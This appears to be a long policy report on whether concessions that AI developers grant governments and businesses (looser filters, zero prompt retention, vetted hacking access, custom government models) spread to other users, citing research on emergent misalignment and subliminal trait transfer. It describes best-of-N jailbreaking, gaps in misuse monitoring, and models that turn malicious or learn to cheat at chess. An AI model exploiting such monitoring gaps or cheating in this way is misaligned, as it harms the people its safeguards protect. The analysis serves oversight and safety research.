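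The June limit on the licence probably survived. Will's list of the main changes between June and September does not include a return to "any lawful Government purpose". The critics interviewed afterwards did not mention one either, though they were looking for ways officials could abuse the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but was referring to a duty to make models accurate and objective. If the clause had also given agencies the right to any lawful use, that would have been a much more obvious complaint.

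One duty in the GSA clause could help reveal concessions made to other customers. A seller must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". If a developer materially loosened its general model to please a large company, the sellers that supply the model to agencies would have to report it. The clause gives the developer's private customers no right to be told. A seller can report only changes it knows about, though, and the small firm in the example would probably know only what the developer announced.

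### From the Pentagon to GSA

The Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025, and GSA's draft is dated February 2026. The two agencies wanted much the same thing.

There is no documented link between GSA's draft clause and the Pentagon's term. The wording is similar but not identical, and GSA's draft cites White House guidance on buying AI, not the Pentagon's order. GSA may have copied the Pentagon, or the White House may have wanted the same term from both agencies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the clause in the context of the Anthropic dispute, but the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

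GSA tried to impose the broad permission on thousands of sellers and their suppliers, most of whom had no part in the Pentagon's bargaining, but withdrew it before it bound any of them. GSA did complete a federal clause that now overrides developers' standard terms and passes down the supply chain to companies that never negotiated with the government. So far the clause seems to impose mostly duties about data, but a later version could impose a wider licence in the same way.

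Their different approaches may explain why the Pentagon succeeded and GSA did not. The Pentagon bargained in private with a handful of developers and could replace any that refused. GSA published its draft and invited comments from a whole industry, whose members shared an interest in keeping control of their products. Firms that didn't care about surveillance or weapons could still oppose the licence for commercial reasons. A firm that resells a model, for example, has good reason not to promise rights it does not own. GSA also had less at stake, since civilian agencies had a less obvious need for uses that developers prohibit.

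An agency that does want such uses may still get them. If the final licence follows the June draft, it will cover whatever purpose the agency writes into its order. An immigration agency, for example, could describe its purpose as any lawful investigation and look for a seller willing to accept that. The Pentagon's term would then spread one order at a time, which would be much harder to see than a clause in the Federal Register.

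GSA meanwhile resumed buying from Anthropic, the developer that had refused the Pentagon. On 27 October FedScoop reported an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use" therefore did not keep it out of civilian agencies for long. The agreement does not prove that GSA accepted Anthropic's usage policy in full, because the new clause had taken effect eight days earlier and overrides conflicting terms wherever it applies.

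The clause could change again. GSA says a formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment, but has given no dates. To bring back the March licence, GSA would have to defend it in public again, unless it first issued another deviation.

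## Exceptions for business customers

Most businesses cannot make a developer accept their own contract terms, as the Pentagon and GSA tried to do. They get exceptions mainly by applying for options that providers already offer to customers who meet certain conditions. Microsoft offers weaker content filters this way. OpenAI and Anthropic offer agreements not to store prompts, and they give security professionals help with hacking that they otherwise block. These options are easier to track than private contracts because the companies publish many of the conditions and older versions of the rules remain available.

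### Microsoft's filters and human reviewers

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own safeguards around them. Its content filters block prompts and answers above a chosen severity, and a separate abuse monitoring process checks for customers who repeatedly misuse the service. Microsoft says this monitoring starts with classifiers that label harmful text and images. Software then scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to severe content and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round the filters. An AI model may review flagged material, and Microsoft employees may look at cases it cannot settle. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

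Customers can apply to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to stop Microsoft's employees from reading their prompts. A hospital might need the second exception, for example, if it has no right to show patients' records to Microsoft. Under that exception, the automated checks appear to continue, but no person at Microsoft settles the doubtful cases, and Microsoft says detection "may be less accurate" as a result. In place of human review, Microsoft relies mainly on choosing which customers to approve.

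Microsoft has opened its Azure OpenAI models to nearly everyone but still limits exceptions to its safeguards to roughly the same group of customers. In July 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required every customer to register and to use the models only for purposes selected on a form. Only customers working with a Microsoft account team could apply for modified filters or monitoring. Microsoft has since dropped the general registration, and every customer can set the severity at which the filters block. But customers still need approval to turn the filters off, and to apply they must have an account team or belong to an eligible programme.

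Microsoft turned down another customer, who asked in January 2025 to have the filters removed completely. The customer, nonplasmic (2025), complained in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, that the filters caused constant problems. One post is weak evidence of how Microsoft decides, but Microsoft presumably assigns account teams to larger customers, so size is probably one of its criteria.

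### Agreements to store no prompts

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of businesses' API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have their prompts and answers left out of the logs, an arrangement known as zero data retention. In return, they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic has similar agreements with some enterprise customers, but it still keeps its classifiers' results, so it can see that a request looked suspicious even after discarding the text.

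OpenAI has also tied this exception to another product, local data storage. A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Australia or Japan must first get approval for reduced logging, so it has to accept weaker monitoring even if it only wanted local storage.

Anthropic tried to withdraw the exception for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, any business using Claude Fable 5 had to let 30 days of prompts and answers be kept, even if it bought the model through another company's cloud. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A report the next day said Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

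In August, Anthropic wrote that its decision to require data logs would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, OpenAI instead committed to keep offering zero retention and pointed out that some rivals' requirements conflicted with customers' obligations.

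In September Anthropic at least partly gave way. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the logs in a cloud account the customer controls. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention. In early December the system was still not generally available, so the temporary exemption remained in use.

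Competition is a plausible cause, since Anthropic had named the risk in advance and OpenAI then made the competing offer. But Techzine, citing a source of Bloomberg's, reported that Anthropic had started on the new storage system before customers complained. That earlier start would explain the storage system better than it would explain the temporary exemption, in which Anthropic gave up something it had called "essential" a few weeks earlier.

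The exemption can also reach companies that never dealt with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as it stood in November, certain products built on Claude may offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. A law firm could therefore receive the exemption through its software supplier. This is a documented case of a concession spreading, although Anthropic can withdraw the terms.

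### What a developer can no longer detect

A developer that doesn't store prompts can still check each request as it arrives and block it, but has much more trouble connecting one request to another. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest engineer could ask any of these questions, and only the combination suggests an attack.

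Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If a classifier misses one variation in a hundred and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Stored classifier results would help, because hundreds of blocked requests from one account look odd. They would help much less against an espionage campaign that spreads harmless-looking requests across many accounts. The developer also cannot read what its model wrote after an attack, or run a better classifier over last month's traffic.

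Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems are meant to restore some of this by analysing requests together while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI learns an alert's category and severity, but not the content, and can act on it. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

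Anthropic's design works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works rather poorly when a company's own managers are misusing the model, because they receive the alert. Anthropic had accepted a similar weakness in Claude Gov, whose risk scores it cannot see. It still runs its real-time classifiers on these customers' traffic and could cut off an account that keeps triggering them.

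OpenAI can withdraw the concession from a single customer by notifying it in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention. OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs that its staff generally cannot read. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also have staff read the content its classifiers flag.

### Vetted access to hacking help

Security professionals often need the same help that criminals want. A penetration tester, with a client's permission, attacks the client's network to find out whether someone else could break in. Developers began offering exceptions for such work as they tightened their default restrictions. Claude Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests, but later Claude models did. OpenAI has trained its models specifically for cyber safety since GPT-5.2. The exceptions therefore give vetted testers back some of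 the access that every customer used to have, though on more capable models.

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work, for the most thoroughly vetted applicants.

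OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at different levels of access to a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking live targets and tests it by breaking into a local, deliberately vulnerable server. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive, not significantly more capable.

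Identity checks and legal liability take the place of refusals. Individuals must show government identification, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey since September. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, only the customer's own staff may use the access, and they may use it only for authorised defensive work. The customer may not sell or share it without written consent, and must cover third parties' claims if someone misuses its credentials. These measures make misuse riskier for the customer and easier to trace, but a dishonest tester who passes the identity checks still gets the exploit.

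Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the July rules, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the current ones.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of access | One | Three | Three |
| Claude models | Opus and Sonnet | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos |
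| Storage of prompts | Required | Required, unless the customer is already exempt | Same, with exempt use limited to internal work |
| Work for clients | Some outside platforms took part | Services run by the approved company's own staff | Also defensive products whose users cannot direct the model |

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access allows authorised attacks and is limited to organisations with specialist teams of up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each new applicant for this level with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Customers at every level still have to follow the usage policy.

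The change to the storage rule weakened an important check. Anthropic had said it needed stored prompts to spot misuse by people whose requests it no longer blocked. In April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero retention were not eligible for the programme. In July they could join by setting up a separate workspace with storage switched on. Since October, Anthropic has let customers with an exemption for its most capable models use the programme without storage. These customers have looser classifiers, and Anthropic has no stored prompts to examine later.

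The two exceptions combine oddly on Amazon's Bedrock service, where customers currently need one to get the other. Bedrock cannot yet support the human review of alerts that the programme normally requires, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers who are exempt from storage.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic at first restricted who could use its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

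Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, had new classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any requests the classifiers flagged. Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, had the hacking safeguards lifted.

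In June, the public received the model but not the permissions that the partners had. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's hacking tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. The early release also had a drawback for the public, because Fable 5 passed most ordinary biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

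Anthropic later extended some of the partners' permissions to other customers. In August, it let enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These customers received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not prompt the model. In October, Anthropic added a Mythos model to its verification programme. By early December, independent researchers with individual subscriptions could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

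The Glasswing partners' access was the first stage of a planned release, and it probably did not cause the later releases. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to all users once it had strong enough safeguards. The order of events and the documented link do point to spread, and Anthropic moved the partners into the new Specialized Access level without asking them to reapply. An ordinary subscriber who doesn't apply still has no right to the partners' version.

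### How resellers pass on a usage policy

Many businesses do not buy directly from the developer. Anthropic's usage policy covers them too, but enforcing it depends on a chain of contracts. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's cloud required customers to follow the policy but only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users did. Anthropic could ask a customer for information and could require Google to suspend the customer's access. Because Anthropic could not see the prompts, it would often have relied on someone else to report that a customer's user had broken the policy.

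Anthropic applied the storage rule to Fable 5 wherever the model was sold, but data from Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform stays in the cloud provider's systems. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive cyber models on other companies' platforms, where it would know less about who was using them and why. Its terms now allow vetted access through Bedrock and require customers with that access to follow OpenAI's own usage policy.

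Microsoft sets its own rules for the OpenAI models it sells. It permits all uses consistent with its product terms and code of conduct, and it decides who may turn off the filters. If OpenAI loosens or tightens its public policy, the change may not apply to Azure customers. A reseller with its own rules can therefore stop a concession from spreading, or make one that the developer did not choose.

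### Published options and private deals

OpenAI argues for "clear, objective criteria" because it does not want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Publishing such criteria could also help keep exceptions from spreading. A customer who fails a published condition cannot simply point to a rival's secret deal, and one who meets it has agreed to limits on use. Outsiders can also see when the conditions change. The public learned only through a lawsuit that the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, whereas anyone could compare Anthropic's July and October rules for security firms.

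The record supports this argument better on permitted uses than on the number of customers. Microsoft has kept its filter exception for a limited group for more than two years. Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for clients, and does not yet allow products that let clients prompt the loosened model. But Anthropic widened the programme twice in about five months, and each change opened the exception to everyone who newly qualified, whereas a private deal would have needed a new negotiation each time. Commercial demand probably encouraged the growth, since many defenders had met high refusal rates. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported those refusals when OpenAI released another permissive version in August.

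The published options also depend on private decisions. Microsoft chooses which customers get an account team, OpenAI refers questions about eligibility for zero retention to its sales staff, and Anthropic and its cloud partners contact eligible organisations directly. Anthropic's storage exemption removed a check from its published cyber programme. Some of the remaining checks rely on applicants' own statements. For example, organisations must attest that they use secure logins, and those applying for the higher levels must attest that they run background checks.

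For government work, the published options are clearly narrower than the private deals. Anthropic is more cautious about admitting companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those companies might pass the capabilities on. OpenAI's cyber programme for governments prohibits offensive operations. A contractor that wanted to help the Pentagon attack a foreign network could not get permission through either programme, even though Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon itself to use Claude for such work.

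## Whether one customer's model can change everyone's

Some of the concessions described so far changed the model itself as well as the rules for using it. Anthropic supplied national security agencies with Claude Gov, which refuses less than the public Claude, and OpenAI gave vetted security testers GPT-5.5-Cyber. A developer can easily keep such a version separate from the public one while both are running. The risk that one will affect the other is greater when the developer trains its next general model, because material made for the customer's version, or produced by it, may end up in the training. OpenAI has documented a roughly similar case, but it involved a habit of mentioning goblins rather than a weakened safeguard. No known public evidence shows that a version made for a government has changed a public model.

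### Four ways to change a model's behaviour

The cheapest way to change a model's behavior for one customer is to put instructions, called a system prompt, in front of each request. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor". A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't affect other customers, whose requests don't include it. But it may not overcome a refusal that the developer trained into the model.

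A developer can also loosen the classifiers for one account without changing the model or anyone else's classifiers. OpenAI, for example, could presumably adjust the classifiers on its Pentagon deployment and leave ChatGPT's as they are.

If the customer needs a model that refuses less, the developer can fine-tune a copy, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), doesn't alter even the copied weights. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, it freezes each large table of weights W₀ and learns a small correction, so that the new version uses

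W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W₀, r is their width (the "rank"), and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can store the correction as a separate file and load it only for the customer who needs it, while everyone else's requests run on W₀ alone.

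Cloud companies promise this separation to customers who fine-tune models on their platforms. Microsoft says such models are "available exclusively for your use" and that it trains no foundation model on a customer's data without permission. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says Amazon uses a customer's fine-tuning data only for that customer's model. These promises protect data the customer supplies, but they don't obviously cover examples a developer writes itself after hearing a customer's complaints. Anthropic used agencies' feedback to build Claude Gov, and it could presumably reuse any training examples it wrote for it.

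The last option is to change the main model, which affects everyone who uses it. A developer might prefer this because maintaining separate versions takes repeated work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. Anthropic probably has to repeat whatever it did to make one Claude Gov model refuse less when it trains the next.

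### When a narrow change has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a customer's copy of a model more than the customer asked for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this "emergent misalignment". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

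Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve models with downloadable weights. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

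GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve other models did so in both training runs. These two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). The models that governments buy are probably at least that large, so the low overall rate isn't very reassuring. The remedy is more reassuring, because stopping the training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

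The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. The paper also notes that nobody has established why such narrow training generalises so widely.

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry could end up with a deceptive model after merely training it to refuse less. Their experiments don't test this, because they trained models to write bad code. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, came closer. They trained two small models to stop refusing in one subject, then measured refusals in others. The results for one of them, Mistral-7B, were:

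| Subject of the request | Refusals before | After training on cybersecurity | After training on general safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Cutting refusals about cybersecurity mostly affected one neighbouring subject, while cutting refusals about general safety affected nearly all of them. Mushtaq and colleagues then mixed in examples of proper refusals from the other subjects, which restored refusals about cybersecurity to their old level but those about bias only to 56.5%. When they added the same examples to ordinary fine-tuning, refusals about bias recovered almost completely.

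An agency that negotiated looser rules only for cyber work could therefore receive a model that also refuses fewer requests on other topics. Any other agency using the same copy could be affected too. The public model would stay the same because the side effects are confined to the copy. Larger models may behave differently from these two, which have about seven billion parameters each.

### The goblin leak

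A developer can train its general model to behave differently when a certain prompt is present, instead of making a copy. OpenAI did this for the Nerdy personality using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers and training makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI unintentionally gave higher rewards to answers that compared things to goblins and gremlins.

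At first the habit appeared mainly where OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI had given the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions had risen during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

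The habit also spread to the next model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and explained that developers reuse earlier models' answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

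This is good evidence that behaviour trained for one setting can spread to every user, because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training data. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because developers routinely measure those and would be more likely to notice a drop, whereas nobody was testing for goblins. Developers might not mind a drop, though, if users had been complaining that the model refused too much.

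*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar partial leak in models trained to give bad advice when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 21–40% of the time with the trigger and 6–16% without it. For dangerous sports advice, the rates were 9–26% and 1–2.5%. The paper attributes the difference to subject matter, because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge and are hard to isolate. Military analysis draws on history, geography and engineering, so it may also be hard to isolate. If so, a separate copy for the government would be safer than a government mode inside the general model.

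### Traits hidden in training data

A developer that reuses a customer-specific model's answers might try to remove everything about weapons or intelligence first. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that such filtering can fail. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
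3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often named the teacher's favourite animal when both came from the same starting model, but a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ. On any input, its output differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how strongly the output responds to each weight. The student starts from the shared weights and takes one training step to reduce the squared gap between its output and the teacher's. This step moves its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that movement and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative.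 So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, even if the input is a list of numbers and δ gave the teacher a preference for owls. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and the argument no longer holds.

Nief and colleagues found a strong but fragile effect in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. When they tested it without the system prompt used in training, the rate was only 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. A developer's products use many different prompts, so this fragility would limit the danger if it also held for larger models.

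*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can pass on more than simple preferences this way. In one test, a teacher trained to count letters answered general questions, with anything related to counting or spelling removed. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for men's names. The French test is the most relevant to customer concessions because the student learned a rule that applied only under a certain condition. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

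Researchers disagree about whether a teacher model can pass a trait to a student that started from a different model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it cannot, because only models that start out alike will link the same odd patterns in the data to the same traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, and their median gain was less than one point.

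The gap between same-model and different-model pairs was smaller when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models this way. They also observed transfer when training all the weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues found. The two teams used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

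A customer-specific model and the public model of the same generation presumably share a starting model, the condition under which transfer is strongest. If the developer trains a later general model from scratch, Tang and colleagues' results suggest that any transfer from text would usually be weak. None of these experiments tested whether a lower refusal rate transfers, but a willingness to cheat, which is a comparable tendency, did transfer through numbers alone.

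*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a trait from the scores another model gives its answers. If a developer used a customer's version to grade the general model during training, the general model could pick up traits without being trained on any text from that version.

According to the district court, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, and the model does not change once deployed, so the Pentagon's use is an unlikely source of training data. Claude Gov could more plausibly affect other models if Anthropic staff used it to write or grade their training examples, though no public source reports that they have.

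### Errors in routing and settings

A customer could also receive another customer's version by mistake. Large developers run many versions of their models on several kinds of hardware, and software routes each request. In August 2025, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Around the same time, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers corrupted answers from three models for several days.

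Those errors made answers worse but are not known to have weakened any safeguard. A similar error could send an ordinary customer's requests to a more permissive model, or apply one account's filter settings to another. This is more likely with versions that run alongside the public ones, as some models for security testers may, than with Claude Gov, which Anthropic limits to people working in classified environments. The developer could undo such an error by correcting the setting, whereas removing a trait from the weights would probably require more training.

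### Fewer refusals for everyone

A large customer could change the public model without a leak. Its complaints might persuade a developer's managers that every model refuses too much, and they might then set a company-wide target for fewer refusals. The Pentagon's proposed clause on "minimal refusal rates" was narrower, applying only to separately defined "OpenAI Mission Models". In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT still refused to help rank targets for drone strikes. This single refusal is weak evidence that OpenAI had not simply given the public whatever the military received.

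Developers also have reason to cut refusals because ordinary users complain about them. A nurse who asks about a fatal drug dose and gets a lecture will want the model changed, and so will a novelist who is refused help with a murder scene. If the developer retrains the general model in response, everyone gets a looser safeguard, but it hasn't spread from one customer to others, because no single customer had it first.

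From outside, the two cases can look the same, but the subjects in which refusals fall offer a clue. A fall in refusals about captured documents or troop movements would suggest a military customer, while a fall across medicine, fiction and law would suggest general complaints. This clue is less reliable because Mushtaq and colleagues found that training a model to refuse less in one subject can lower refusals in several others. Timing helps a little, because a change that appeared in the public model before any customer's version cannot have come from that version.

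### What the public record contains

The most detailed public account of a government version is the district court's ruling of August 2026. Its statement of facts compares Claude Gov with the commercial Claude but mentions no effect of one on the other. The court had little reason to look for such an effect, because the dispute was about whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's model. Anthropic's launch announcement calls Claude Gov a "custom set" of models and doesn't discuss the public ones.

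Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, gives a little more evidence that specialised models are kept separate from general ones. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it wrote the document for "mainline, general-access" models and that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic was evidently training the two groups towards somewhat different goals, but the document doesn't show whether they shared training data.

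OpenAI says it was unwilling to remove important technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If that is accurate, there was less of a concession that could spread to its other models. But OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement doesn't cover how it trains later public models.

The most useful disclosure would be where a public model's training data came from. In the system card, the report that usually accompanies a new model, a developer could list the models that wrote or graded the training examples and state whether any were customer-specific versions. It could also say whether it had reused examples or rewards designed for a particular customer. Describing the content of the data would not be enough, because the experiments on hidden traits suggest that harmless-looking text can pass a tendency from the model that wrote it to a model trained on it.

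It would also help if the developer put the same questions to each new public model and to the government version, then published the refusal rates by subject. Outsiders can already run part of this test on the public models, but it would show only whether and when refusals about military subjects had fallen, not why. To find out where the goblins came from, OpenAI had to examine its rewards, compare samples from training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and search its fine-tuning data. Someone investigating a fall in refusals would need the same kinds of records, which only the developer has.

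## Cloud contracts with the Dutch, Israeli and US governments

Cloud companies agreed special terms with governments years before AI developers did, and outsiders know more about what happened to those terms. Microsoft gave all its business customers privacy terms it had negotiated with the Dutch government, and later made security logs available that it had sold only with premium licences. It also let engineers in China help maintain Pentagon systems, under a workaround that resembled one it used for other US departments. Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel not to enforce some of their own rules, and there is no public sign that another government received the same promise. The Dutch terms and the logs gave customers more protection, so they help show whether safeguards spread as readily as exemptions do.

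### The Dutch review of Microsoft Office

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security negotiates with Microsoft over the software on about 300,000 government workstations. In 2018 it hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the business version of Office. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* reported that Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook regularly sent data on employees' behaviour to Microsoft servers in the United States. Office could record when a civil servant pressed the backspace key several times in a row. When someone looked up a word in the online translation service, Microsoft could also collect the sentences before and after it.

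Microsoft told the reviewers that Office sent 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 in Windows 10, and that 20 to 30 teams of engineers worked with the data. Customers could not inspect the data, limit it or switch it off. Microsoft kept it for between 30 days and 18 months, or longer if it saw a need. It used the data for seven purposes, including developing new products and showing users recommendations, and for any other purpose it considered compatible with them.

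The last part was also a legal problem. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" only follows a customer's instructions. Microsoft called itself a processor for most of this data, but the reviewers concluded that it was acting as a controller. They found eight high risks to people's privacy. In a statement to The Next Web (2018), Microsoft said it was committed to its customers' privacy and to making Office comply with the law, and that it looked forward to resolving the ministry's concerns.

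Microsoft and the Dutch government finished negotiating in May 2019. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), Microsoft agreed to act only as a data processor for its online services and the installed version of Office. It could use the data only to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date, and keep it secure. The government also won the right to audit Microsoft. The deal did not yet cover Windows 10 or the mobile Office apps, at least three of which were sending usage data to an American marketing company.

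Other customers received the technical changes before the contractual ones. From the end of April 2019, administrators worldwide could choose how much data Office sent, and employees could see that data with a viewing tool. In July the new contract terms still applied only to the Dutch central government. A Dutch hospital could therefore reduce the data Office sent, but it had no promise about what Microsoft would do with the rest. Privacy Company advised such organisations to negotiate similar guarantees, preferably through a professional association.

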